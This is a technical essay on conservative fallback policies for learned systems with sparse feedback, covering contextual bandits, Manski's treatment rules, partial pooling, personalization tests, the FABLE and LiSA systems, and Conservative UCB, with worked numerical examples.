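# Conservative Fallback Policies for Learned Systems under Sparse Feedback

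## What a conservative fallback is and why sparse feedback calls for one

Under a conservative fallback policy, a learned system stops tailoring its output to the case at hand and uses a well-tested default instead. A system needs such a policy when it handles many kinds of cases but learns the outcome of only a few. For example, an assistant built on a large language model might answer one user at length and another in two lines, based on a few ratings from each. If those ratings are misleading, both users would have been better served by the style that suits most people.

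Researchers usually study this choice as a *contextual bandit* problem. In each round, the system observes a context, picks an action and collects a reward. In the news site example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the context is the visitor's location and demographics, the action is the headline displayed, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A policy maps contexts to actions, and a context-specific policy may pick a different action in each context. The default, which many papers call the baseline, always picks the action with the best record over all contexts combined.

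Such a default usually exists already. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues observe in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) that firms in marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics commonly have a reliable baseline policy in production, though it is often not the best possible. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022), which takes a farmer's existing strategy as its baseline, assumes that the learner knows the baseline's reward because long use has produced so much data about it.

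The economist Manski compares two simple rules a planner could use to assign treatments to a mixed population. One picks the treatment with the best success rate in the whole sample, and the other picks the treatment with the best success rate in each subgroup. The second rule, like any context-specific policy, can match treatments to people, but it has to compare success rates in much smaller samples. Sparse feedback shrinks those samples further, until the rule's choices mostly reflect noise.

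### The parts of a fallback rule

A fallback rule has four parts: an estimate of how well the context-specific output would perform, with some measure of the estimate's error; a trigger for abandoning that output; a default to use instead; and a condition for switching back.

Control engineers have built all four into hardware in the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a pavement about two metres wide. A controller trained by trial and error steers the robot. At every step, a decision module predicts where the next command would take the robot. If the predicted state lies outside the region from which a simpler, analysed controller can safely recover, the simpler controller takes over. It keeps control for at least a set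 *dwell time*, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The learned controller resumes only when the dwell time has run out and its next predicted state is safe.

Older designs lacked the fourth part. In the traditional Simplex scheme, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the baseline controller stays in charge forever after a switch, so a single false alarm has the same consequence as a real failure. A trigger can also fire too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that overestimating the recoverable region is unsafe, while underestimating it forces premature switches away from the better controller. The paper's method reduces these premature switches by computing the region at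 run time from the robot's current situation, instead of relying on one worst-case region for all situations.

The statistical version has the same parts. In *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), the learner keeps a confidence interval for each action's mean reward and tracks a budget, which is the reward it has certainly earned above a required minimum. Before trying a new action, it computes the lowest plausible budget that would result. If that is negative, it plays the default action, which rebuilds the budget, and resumes exploring once the budget allows. Unlike the robot's trigger, which depends on where the robot is about to go, this one depends on everything the learner has earned so far.

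FABLE, the method that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, uses a default more loosely. It decides for each user whether a language-model agent should consult its memory, seek more information or shorten its answer. It scores each option by taking a fixed default score, subtracting a fixed penalty and adding a learned term for how that user departs from the default. The system therefore has to learn only this last term from scarce feedback. FABLE acts on the term before the evidence is firm. It draws a plausible value at random and acts as if that value were correct, so an uncertain preference can already change what the user gets. It applies a stricter rule to the agent's lasting record of the user, adding a preference only when its confidence interval excludes zero and a minimum number of informative observations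 has come in.

### What context is worth: an example with 20 contexts

Suppose that a system meets 20 equally common contexts and can give either of two outputs, A or B. A is the default.

| Contexts | Share of cases | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 | 75% | 60% | 40% |

Giving A to everyone produces 0.60 successes per case. Giving B to everyone produces 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. A system with access to the table would give B in the five contexts where it does better and A elsewhere, producing 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65. Choosing by context therefore adds at most 0.05 successes per case.

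Manski gives the general formula. Write x for the context, t for the output and y(t) for the reward that output t would bring. The value of context information is

V = E[max over t of E(y(t) | x)] − max over t of E[y(t)].

The first term is the average reward from choosing the best output in each context. The second is the average reward from the single output that does best across all contexts. V cannot be negative, since a chooser who sees the context can ignore it, and V is zero whenever the same output is best in every context. V can therefore be zero even when the context predicts rewards very well. For example, if A succeeds 90% of the time with some users and 30% with others, and B always does ten points worse, A is the better output for both groups.

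A system can gain at most 0.05 over the default, and one that has to estimate the table will gain less. Every wrong choice in the example loses 0.20, whether the system gives B where A was better or the reverse. If it errs with probability p in each context, it earns 0.65 − 0.20p on average, which beats the default only when p is below one quarter. A system that picks the right output in 70% of contexts earns 0.59, slightly less than the 0.60 it would earn by ignoring the context and always giving the default.

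### Regret, confidence bounds and two kinds of variance

*Regret* is the reward lost against a stated benchmark, so a claim of low regret means little unless the reader knows the benchmark. Slivkins uses the best single action as the benchmark. Regret over T rounds is then T times that action's mean reward, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the actions the learner took. Over 1,000 cases of the example, choosing B for everyone has a regret of 100 successes against choosing A for everyone. Choosing A for everyone has zero regret against the best single action, but a regret of 50 against the perfect context-specific policy.

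A *confidence bound* is a limit on the true value that holds with a stated probability, provided its assumptions are met. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound equal to the observed average minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance of error. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) uses this inequality. If B has succeeded in eight of ten reported cases in one context and δ is 5%, the lower bound is 0.80 − 0.39 = 0.41. B's observed average is well above A's 0.60, but the data are also compatible with B being much worse than A.

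That calculation assumes independent observations and a sample size set in advance. A learner that chooses its next action based on past results breaks the assumption. In Slivkins's example, an algorithm tries an action twice, and tries it a third time only if both attempts earned nothing, so the sample size depends on the results. He uses a wider margin, √(2 ln T/n), which holds for all actions and all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Over T = 1,000 rounds, n = 10 observations give a margin of about 1.18, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Sharper bounds exist, but a bound that must hold at every check will always be wider than one for a single check.

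The spread of rewards comes from two sources. *Outcome variance* is the spread that would remain even if the system knew the success rate exactly. For B in a good context, it is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. *Estimation variance* is the uncertainty about the success rate itself, which shrinks with feedback. For B in the same context, it is 0.16/10 = 0.016 after ten independent reports and 0.0016 after a hundred. The default, A, has an outcome variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 however thoroughly it has been tested, which is higher than B's in the contexts where B is better. Penalizing outcome variance can therefore push a system away from a well-tested default, while penalizing estimation variance can push it towards one.

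The same distinction is why theorists often work with *pseudo-regret*, which uses the mean rewards of the chosen actions instead of the rewards actually received. Wu and colleagues use it so that noise in the rewards does not hide the losses from exploration.

### Stable, changing and adversarial settings

Every number so far is based on a stable random setting, in which each output has a fixed success rate in each context and every case is an independent draw. In that setting, evidence accumulates, and an old report is as informative as a new one.

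In a changing setting, success rates may drift or jump, and so may the mix of contexts. If the five contexts that favour B grew from a quarter of all cases to half, with every success rate in the table unchanged, B for everyone would earn 0.60, the same as A, and perfect choice would earn 0.70. Slivkins treats contextual bandits as a middle ground because rewards may differ from one round to the next, as long as the observed context fully explains the difference. If something outside the recorded context also affects rewards, the same context can recur with different success rates.

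An adversarial setting does not assume that payouts follow a fixed distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round. An *oblivious* adversary sets the payouts without regard to the gambler's choices, while a non-oblivious one reacts to them. Regret is hard to interpret in the non-oblivious case because it compares the gambler's winnings with what a single machine would have paid under the payouts actually set, and the owner might have set different payouts if the gambler had stayed with that machine.

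### How feedback is sparse

In the simplest case, feedback is sparse because users rarely give it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. Users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, with a thumbs up or down. At that rate, 10,000 cases of the 20-context example would produce 60 reports, or three per context to cover both A and B. New users have no record at all, which is known as the *cold-start* problem. *T-POP* (2025) addresses it by asking users to compare pairs of outputs while the model is writing, which collects more feedback but interrupts them.

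Rare feedback also tends to be selective. Positive feedback makes up 1.25% of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which attributes the low figure to satisfied users ending the conversation. Having many ratings does not fix this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on 42,857 rated interactions with Anthropic's model Claude from October 2024 alone, 75.7% of them positive, and warns that people who click the rating buttons are a self-selected group whose rated interactions may differ from ordinary use. Confidence bounds don't account for this difference because they measure the error that comes from a small sample. If the users who rate are unusual, 42,857 ratings would give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

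Feedback may also come late. In the basic bandit model, a doctor sees how well a treatment worked before treating the next patient, but in practice later patients may be treated before the first result is known. Suppose reports in the example arrive 500 cases late. A system that wrongly gives B in the 15 unfavourable contexts, which make up 375 of those 500 cases, would lose about 75 successes before the first report arrived. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) treats sparse and delayed feedback as one problem and criticizes the usual exploration methods for contextual bandits as myopic.

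Coarse feedback arrives on time but covers too many decisions at once. FABLE's full catalogue has five memory modes, six ways of acquiring information and six response styles, which make 180 combinations, and the user's reaction to a whole combination is reduced to a single number between −1 and 1. To learn from so little feedback, FABLE shares evidence between combinations that have a component in common. Jin and colleagues tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with a smaller set of 18 combinations. The full system scored 0.640 on a reward that mixed task success with a synthetic preference about answer length, compared with 0.563 for the unmodified agent. But a version that started from the user's stated preferences and never learned from feedback scored 0.635, while a version that learned from feedback without those preferences scored only 0.569. With 20 learning tasks per domain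 in each run, nearly all the gain came from what the system knew about the user at the start.

Last, the system may see the reward only for the action it chose, which is called *bandit feedback*. An investor who buys one stock can look up how the others did, and a shop that makes a sale learns that the customer would also have paid less, but a news site learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. A system that gives A to everyone collects reports only about A, so its estimate of B never changes. The fictional manager in Wu and colleagues calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since exploring may cost too much and the learner cannot improve without it. A system that falls back because it knows too little about B also stops collecting evidence about B, so it may never meet its condition for returning unless it keeps trying B in a small share of cases or gets the evidence elsewhere.

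## How much feedback a context needs before it gets its own output

A system that keeps trying both outputs will eventually collect enough reports to choose separately in each context. Manski estimates how many reports that takes by comparing his two rules on data from a randomized experiment. The *conditional success rule* chooses within each context, and the *unconditional success rule* makes one choice for everyone.

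With unlimited data, the conditional rule's advantage equals V, the value of context information. With limited data the rule will sometimes pick the wrong output, and Manski uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how often. Suppose the true success rates of two outputs differ by δ in some context, and the system has n reports on each output there. The observed averages then come out in the wrong order with probability at most exp(−nδ²). A wrong choice costs δ, so the expected loss in that context is at most δ·exp(−nδ²). The conditional rule therefore does better on average whenever

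Σ P(x) · δ(x) · exp(−n·δ(x)²) < V,

where P(x) is the share of cases in context x and δ(x) is the gap between the outputs there. The left side is the most that sampling error can cost, and the right side is the most that context can add.

Manski's numerical illustration has two equally common groups and two treatments that each succeed half the time overall. If the treatments' success rates differ by 0.1 in each group, in opposite directions, the condition holds from n = 70, where n is the number of people given each treatment in each group. That means an experiment with 280 people. As the gap grows to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the required n falls to 18, 8 and 5, because mistakes become much rarer even though each one does more harm.

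Researchers often report results for a subgroup only if the difference between treatments is statistically significant there. In the same illustration, reaching a t-statistic above 2 would take 196 people per treatment per group for a gap of 0.1, 48 for a gap of 0.2 and 20 for a gap of 0.3. A planner who waited for significance would keep treating everyone alike long after treating the groups separately had become the better choice on average.

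Waiting could still make sense for a planner who minds a bad departure from the default more than a missed improvement. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews the literature that grew out of Manski's work and describes how Tetenov (2012) added this asymmetry. Tetenov's planner weights the loss from adopting a worse treatment K times as heavily as the loss from rejecting a better one, and minimizes the largest possible weighted loss. The planner therefore adopts the new treatment only if its estimated advantage exceeds a cutoff that rises with K. The formulas give a cutoff of about 0.4 standard errors for K = 3. The usual one-sided 5% test, which has a cutoff of 1.645 standard errors, is right only if K is about 100.

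Manski acknowledges that his condition is difficult to apply in practice because it depends on the true success rates, and a planner who knew those would not need the experiment. The planner can use estimates instead, or state a prior belief about the rates, but Manski considers both remedies incomplete.

### The crossover in the 20-context example

In the example with 20 contexts, a wrong choice loses 0.20 in either kind of context, and V is 0.05. Manski's condition becomes 0.20 · exp(−0.04n) < 0.05, which holds once n reaches 35. Collecting 35 reports on each of the two outputs in every context takes 1,400 reports in total.

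The actual requirement is much lower, because a system that chooses an output for each context only needs an error rate below the break-even point of 25%. With one report on each output, the worse output gets the better report with probability 0.12 in the five contexts that favour B, and the two outputs tie with probability 0.56. In the other 15 contexts, these probabilities are 0.16 and 0.48. If the system breaks ties at random, it chooses the worse output 40% of the time in both kinds of context.

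For larger n, a normal approximation gives a quick answer. The difference between the two observed averages has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of √(0.40/n) in the contexts that favour B, and √(0.48/n) in the others. The error rate drops below 25% once 0.20 exceeds 0.674 standard deviations, which happens at n = 4.5 and n = 5.5 respectively. The exact binomial probabilities agree:

| Reports per output per context | Reports in all | Wrong choices | Successes per case |
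|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40.0% | 0.570 |
| 3 | 120 | 31.4% | 0.587 |
| 5 | 200 | 26.2% | 0.598 |
| 6 | 240 | 24.2% | 0.602 |
| 10 | 400 | 18.1% | 0.614 |

A context's own output just exceeds the default's 0.600 with six reports and falls just short with five. Manski's condition requires almost six times as many reports because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every bounded outcome, including ones much noisier than these.

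Even after reaching the crossover, a system may need many more cases to make up for the successes it lost while collecting reports. If users rate 0.6% of cases, as they did on Cider Chat, 240 reports take about 40,000 cases. Half of those cases get B, which does worse than A by 0.10 on average, so the system loses about 2,000 successes. At six reports per output per context, the gain is only 0.0016 per case, and making up the loss would take some 1.2 million further cases. Stopping at ten reports loses more, about 3,300 successes, but the gain is larger and makes up the loss in roughly 240,000 cases. Neither experiment is worth running if only 100,000 cases are expected.

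These figures assume that the system already knows that A is the better output overall. If it had to pick its default from the same reports, as the unconditional success rule does, it would sometimes pick B. By a normal approximation, the conditional rule would then do as well as the default at about three reports per output per context instead of six. Much of the reason for waiting is therefore that the default has a long record.

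### What worst-case reasoning recommends

The crossover in the example depends on the success rates, which a real system would not know. Many theorists avoid guessing these rates by using the *minimax regret* criterion. They find each rule's largest regret across all possible success rates, then choose the rule for which it is smallest.

By this standard, a context needs hardly any feedback of its own. In Opocher's version of Manski's result, grouping contexts creates approximation error, while separating them creates estimation error. With 20 equally common contexts and outcomes of 0 or 1, a single output does worst when A always works and B never does in ten contexts, and the reverse holds in the other ten. Any single output then loses 0.50 per case compared with perfect choice. If the output is chosen separately for each context, using one report per output, Manski's bound on the loss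 is 0.43. Separate choice therefore has the better worst case even at n = 1, although it earns only 0.570 in the example, compared with 0.600 for the default.

Stoye (2009) generalized this. As Opocher explains it, if nothing limits how much success rates can vary between contexts, the minimax problem splits into an independent problem for each context, and pooling reports across contexts is never optimal. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) also notes that a rule with no pooling can be minimax-regret optimal if no restrictions link the contexts.

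Spreading a fixed number of reports over more contexts leaves more contexts with none. If the context is a continuous measurement, such as a user's exact response time, no value ever recurs, so every new context starts with no reports. The minimax rule then makes no use of the data and chooses between two unknown outputs by a coin toss.

If the system knows the default's success rate, Stoye's rule gives the new output, B, with a probability equal to the default's failure rate. For example, if the default succeeds 60% of the time, the rule gives B 40% of the time. To see why, let p be the probability of giving B. Compared with always giving the better output, the system loses 0.60p if B always fails and 0.40(1 − p) if B always succeeds. The two losses are equal at p = 0.40, where each is 0.24, whereas always giving the default risks a loss of 0.40. But the rule would give B to 40% of users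 in a new context even after B had failed in thousands of similar ones.

It does so because Stoye's 2009 setting allows success rates in one context to be unrelated to those in the next. Opocher notes that the distributions used to prove such worst cases are often implausible in practice, a criticism he also finds in Stoye's 2012 paper. That paper adds a limit: moving from one context to another can't change the success rate of either output by more than some amount κ. Stoye shows that, under this limit, the minimax rule pools reports across contexts in a range of cases. At κ = 0, each output has the same success rate in every context, so there is no reason to separate the contexts. In the 20-context example, B's success rate varies by 0.40, so κ would have to be at least that large.

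Whether to pool therefore depends on how much the contexts can differ. Partial pooling estimates this from many contexts, because it can't be estimated from a single context, however much data that context has.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a context's success rate as a weighted average of the context's own data and the population's. Suppose that true success rates vary between contexts with mean μ and variance v. In one context, n reports have an average of ȳ, and the outcome variance of a single report is s². The estimate is wȳ + (1 − w)μ, and its expected squared error is

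w² · s²/n + (1 − w)² · v.

The first term is the noise in the context's own average. The second is the error from treating the context as typical. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = v / (v + s²/n) = n / (n + s²/v).

The ratio s²/v is the number of reports at which a context's own record gets a weight of one half. In the example, B succeeds 50% of the time on average, v is 0.03 and the average outcome variance s² is 0.22, so the ratio is 7.3. A context's own record gets a weight of 0.12 after one report, 0.45 after six and 0.87 after fifty. For A, which succeeds 60% of the time in every context, v is zero, so a context's own record always gets zero weight.

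The formula requires μ and v, which a system has to estimate from the same sparse reports. Stein in 1956, and James and Stein in 1961, proved that this can work without any assumption about how the true values are distributed. Take k averages with normal errors and the same known variance. Pulling all of them towards a fixed point, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower total expected squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are, as long as k is at least three. If the fixed point is replaced by the average of all k, then k must be at least four, and the weight on each context's own average becomes

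w = 1 − (k − 3)(s²/n) / Σ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)²,

where ȳⱼ is the average in context j and ȳ is the average over all contexts. When the averages are no more scattered than noise alone would make them, the weight is close to zero.

In the best-known demonstration, published in the 1970s, Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. The James-Stein estimator gave a player's own record a weight of only about 0.21, and this shrinkage reduced the total squared prediction error by a factor of about 3.5. By the formula above, a weight of 0.21 after 45 at-bats means a player would need roughly 170 at-bats before his own record counted for half of the estimate.

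The guarantee covers the total error over all players. Shrinkage pulls the estimate for an exceptional player towards those for ordinary players, which can make it worse even when the total error falls.

### Switching and blending

A system can use partial pooling even when it must choose either A or B. Suppose A's success rate is known to be 0.60 and the system has n reports on B in each context. It chooses B if the blended estimate exceeds 0.60, which requires an observed average above 0.50 + 0.10/w, where w is the weight on that average. After a single success, the blended estimate is only 0.56, so the system keeps A. With three reports, it chooses B only if all three were successes, and with six, only if at least five were. The table compares this rule with one that uses the raw average for B.

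| Reports on B per context | Successes per case, raw average | Successes per case, blended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.616 |
| 6 | 0.618 | 0.627 |

A hard switch would keep A until a context had, say, six reports on B and then use the raw average. It would earn 0.600 with three reports and 0.618 with six, less than the blended rule in both cases. The hard switch discards early evidence strong enough to act on, and later gives the evidence too much weight. It is easier to audit, though. Some methods for learning from logged data use a version of it, copying the default wherever counts are low.

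The blended rule's results depend on correct values of μ and v. A system that overestimated v would give weak evidence too much weight and could fall below 0.600. The rule is also designed to maximize the average, so it acts on two successes out of two, which is little evidence by most other standards.

Manski had suggested looking for such hybrids of his two rules. Opocher credits Ishihara and Kurisu (2025) with a version that chooses the weight by worst-case regret instead of squared error. It assumes that one output's advantage over the other in any context differs from its population average by at most κ, and picks the weight that minimizes an upper bound on the largest regret. If contexts differ moderately, blending has strictly smaller worst-case regret than either full pooling or full separation. So the case for pooling holds under Stoye's own criterion when the contexts are related.

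The form of the feedback partly determines how much a system can gain from methods more elaborate than blending. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict how the other 19 had answered, then repeated this with the scale reduced to five points and to two. One method pulled the observed distribution of answers towards a prior, a form of partial pooling. The other was a supervised model trained on earlier questions.

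With two-point answers, the methods performed almost equally well. With five-point answers, the supervised model needed about 44% fewer people than averaging to reach the same accuracy, and with eleven-point answers about 54% fewer. Averaging loses information on the longer scales because it estimates the share of people at or below each point, which reduces each answer to a yes or a no. A thumbs up or down is already a yes or a no, so nothing is lost. A system that collects only thumbs therefore has little to gain from a more sophisticated method, while one that collects star ratings may need only about half as many people. This reduction requires a stock of earlier questions with many answers each, which a new system won't have.

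### Testing whether personalization pays

Before deciding how much data each context needs, an operator may want to know whether separate outputs are worth having. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, test whether the best personalized policy would outperform the best single intervention, which amounts to testing whether V is positive. Their method shuffles a dataset and splits it into six parts. It uses three parts to learn a personalized policy and the best single intervention, and others to model outcomes and the probability of each intervention. It then estimates the difference in performance between the policy and the single intervention on a held-out part. The method rotates the parts, repeats the process over many shuffles and combines the results.

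The test was tried on data from 10,214 participants in a trial of Job Corps, a US job-training programme. The data were first changed to make training the wrong choice for participants aged 18 to 19, by raising the control group's weekly wages by $30 and lowering the trainees' by $5 in that age group. This created a known benefit from assigning training by age. The test found that doing so would add about $10 a week per person, an estimate 3.6 times its standard error. A simpler method that learned from one half of the data and evaluated on the other half missed the benefit in 11% of random splits.

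In a trial of a drug, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression, with 647 patients and 50 baseline characteristics, the test found no significant benefit from personalizing. The simpler method found one in 8% of random splits, so an analyst who used one of those splits would have recommended personalizing because of chance. The lack of a significant result doesn't show that all patients should get the same treatment. Job Corps had more than fifteen times as many people and needed to distinguish only three age groups.

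Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, show how a system can appear to benefit from personalization when there is nothing to personalize. They simulated five messages whose success rates, evenly spaced from 17% to 23%, were the same for every recipient. A context-specific policy still beat random choice by 11.6%. All of the gain came from avoiding the worse messages, and sending everyone the best one would have beaten random choice by 15%. But the best message was hard to identify. In 31% of simulations, different messages did best in the training and evaluation data.

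A policy that spreads its choices over several messages is partly protected if the message that seemed best is not, and this protection can look like a benefit of tailoring. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the gain over the best single message, using an estimator that combines a model of outcomes with a correction based on the logged results. In their simulations with no real differences between users, this estimate stayed near zero or below, while an estimate from the outcome model alone showed a false gain of up to 32%. With real differences, the recommended estimate ranged from 72 to 143 points of relative improvement, depending on the number of messages.

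They also applied the check to push notifications on a consumer marketplace. Only the context-specific policy beat random choice, but its estimated gain over the best single message was about zero. They describe this evidence as anecdotal because it comes from five messages and a single split of the data. The simulations are more useful for a fallback rule because they show that part of the apparent gain from personalizing disappears once a system has a reliable default.

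A much larger dataset comes from tutoring. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied an online tutor that shows a hint, a definition or some other help after a wrong answer. The data covered 43,355 of these help actions across 10,210 questions. Students received help more than 23.8 million times, or about 550 times per action. The system learned which action worked best for each question and gave it to every student who got that question wrong. In a live test with more than 166,000 practice sessions, this did significantly better than choosing actions at random.

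Schmucker and colleagues then asked whether the tutor should also use information about the student, such as ability estimates or response times. For some questions, certain actions helped some students more than others, but the differences were often too small for a policy tailored to the student to improve significantly on a well-chosen action for everyone.

The tutor is already context-specific in that each question has its own output. Hundreds of observations per action were enough to support a separate output for each question, and splitting them further by student often added little. An earlier experiment had 2,923 questions but an average of only 6.5 observations per action, and its learned policy was only slightly better than random choice. Six observations were just enough in the 20-context example because two outputs differed by 0.20. With more candidate outputs and smaller differences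 between them, choices based on six observations are mostly guesses.

### Learning departures and local rules

Two recent systems built around language models start from general behaviour and learn only where to depart from it. FABLE, described earlier, has a fixed default score and a learned user-specific term, and it uses a user's stated preferences as the starting estimate of that term. Jin and colleagues treat each stated preference as if it were an observation with a chosen precision κ. In the simplest case, with one preference and n later reactions that have noise variance s², the weight on the reactions is n/(n + κs²). This is the partial pooling formula with 1/κ in place of v. A designer who trusts users' stated preferences sets κ high, so it takes more reactions to override them.

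Unlike ordinary partial pooling, FABLE doesn't learn this number from the variation between users. It keeps a separate estimate for each user, so one user's reactions never affect another's starting point. In the experiment, half of the simulated users wanted concise answers and half wanted more explanation, so sharing one set of preferences among all users in a domain would not have helped. A learner that did this scored 0.552 on the combined reward, compared with 0.558 for the fixed default score and 0.580 for a separate learner per user that started without stated preferences. These differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs.

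FABLE's own learning from feedback improved how well answer length matched the user's preference by 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.045. It had no measurable effect on task success.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. The right decision often depends on local norms, such as what colleagues may tell each other about a client. The guardrail itself stays fixed. When users report mistakes, a second model turns the reports into broad written rules, for example that people in confidential professions may still share public information. In later cases, the system retrieves rules that resemble the case and adds them to the guardrail's instructions. If no rule applies, the guardrail decides as it would have without any reports.

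For each broad rule, LiSA counts the supporting reports, s, and the contradicting reports, c. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the rule is correct in a new case has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and LiSA uses the rule only if a low quantile of that distribution exceeds a threshold. At the 5% quantile, a rule with no contradicting reports scores 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.76 after ten, and 0.87 after twenty. The operator can set separate thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them, much as Tetenov's planner weighs two kinds of mistake differently.

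Broad rules fail where similar cases call for different decisions. If a rule applies one decision to a whole group, splitting the group can correct at most the minority of cases that need the other decision. For a group that makes up 10% of all cases, of which 30% should be refused, splitting can fix at most 3% of all decisions. Kim and colleagues therefore create narrower local rules only where reports within a group conflict. These rules are exempt from the evidence threshold, which would suppress most of them. Instead, the guardrail receives them with their counts and weighs them itself.

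The LiSA paper tests the system on three benchmarks of privacy and harmful behaviour by agents. In the simulation, the system receives corrections at the end of each day for the cases it got wrong. The results below are macro-F1 scores from the last day, averaged over the benchmarks. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to allowing and refusing.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports wrong |
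|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail, no learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Retrieval of similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules only (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

With correct reports, local rules accounted for most of the gain over broad rules. Removing them lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the evidence threshold lowered it only to 0.959, but results then varied about twice as much between runs. The threshold mattered much more when 20% of reports were wrong. Without it, the score fell to 0.854. A threshold based on the plain success rate s/(s + c) reached only 0.883, because that rate can be as high after one favourable report as after twenty.

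The simulation fed back each day's mistakes, but users of a deployed guardrail may report very few mistakes and may not notice when it wrongly allows an action. Rules would then take much longer to pass the threshold, and missing reports could bias the counts in a way that the Beta distribution doesn't account for. Fewer reports would also make it harder to find the disagreements that lead LiSA to create local rules, so the guardrail would keep applying broad rules to cases that need an exception.

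## Limiting losses against the default while learning

A system can learn whether a context deserves its own output only by giving that output to some users, who might have been better served by the default. Conservative bandit algorithms limit the losses from these trials. Wu and colleagues set the limit as a share of the default's earnings, because the manager in their fictional example cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point in time.

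Write μ₀ for the default's mean reward, μ(s) for the mean reward of the output used in round s, and α for the share that the operator is willing to lose. The constraint is

μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every round t.

If the default succeeds 60% of the time and α is 0.1, the system must average at least 0.54 expected successes per round. This applies from the first round onwards, so good results later cannot make up for an early shortfall. The requirement is hard to meet because an ordinary learner experiments most at the start, before it has built up any surplus to offset its mistakes.

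### Conservative UCB step by step

Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, adds the budget check described earlier to a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Each round has four steps:

1. For every output except the default, compute a confidence interval from the reports so far. If the lower end is negative, replace it with zero. For the default, whose mean the system knows, both ends equal μ₀.
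2. Take the output with the highest upper bound as the candidate. An output can rank highest because it has done well or because it has few reports.
3. Add up the current lower bounds of the outputs used in all past rounds, add the candidate's lower bound, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t. The result is the lowest plausible budget if the system uses the candidate.
4. Use the candidate if that figure is zero or more. Otherwise, use the default.

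The constraint then holds in every round as long as the confidence intervals do, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

With a default mean of 0.6 and α = 0.1, each default round earns 0.60 against a minimum of 0.54, so it adds 0.06 to the budget. An output without reports has a lower bound of zero, so trying it uses 0.54 of the budget. Nine default rounds therefore add enough for one trial, and the first trial comes in round ten. The number of default rounds needed per early trial is (1 − α)/α, whatever the default's mean. An operator who tolerates a 5% loss needs 19, and one who tolerates 1% needs 99.

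The budget has to cover every trial, including those that return no feedback. If one trial in ten returns feedback, each early observation requires about 90 default rounds. At the 0.6% rating rate on Cider Chat, it would require 1,500.

Trials become cheaper as reports come in, because step 3 values all past trials at the latest lower bound. Take a single context and a single alternative, B, and suppose that every trial returns a report and B's observed average stays at its true value. The simplest margin in Wu and colleagues' paper, rescaled for outcomes of 0 or 1, is √(ln(s³/δ)/(2s)) after s reports. With δ = 5%, the calculation gives:

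| | B succeeds 80% of the time | B succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of B before the system settles | 35 | 244 |
| Default rounds needed to pay for them | 110 | 1,384 |
| Output used from then on | B | Default |

The good output soon produces enough successes to cover its own trials. The bad one takes much longer to rule out, because the system must keep using the default to build up room for more trials until B's upper bound falls below 0.60. Those 244 trials actually lose about 49 successes, or 5% of what the default would have produced over the same 1,628 rounds. The operator had accepted a loss of 10%, so half of the allowance goes unused. If only one trial in ten returned a report, the system would need ten times as many trials and default rounds.

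### Saving the whole budget first

The most cautious alternative is to use the default until the system has enough successes to meet the minimum for the whole period, whatever happens later. Over 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1, this would take the first 9,000 rounds, which would produce the required 5,400 successes. The system could then explore freely for the remaining 1,000 rounds, but it would have little time left to use what it learned.

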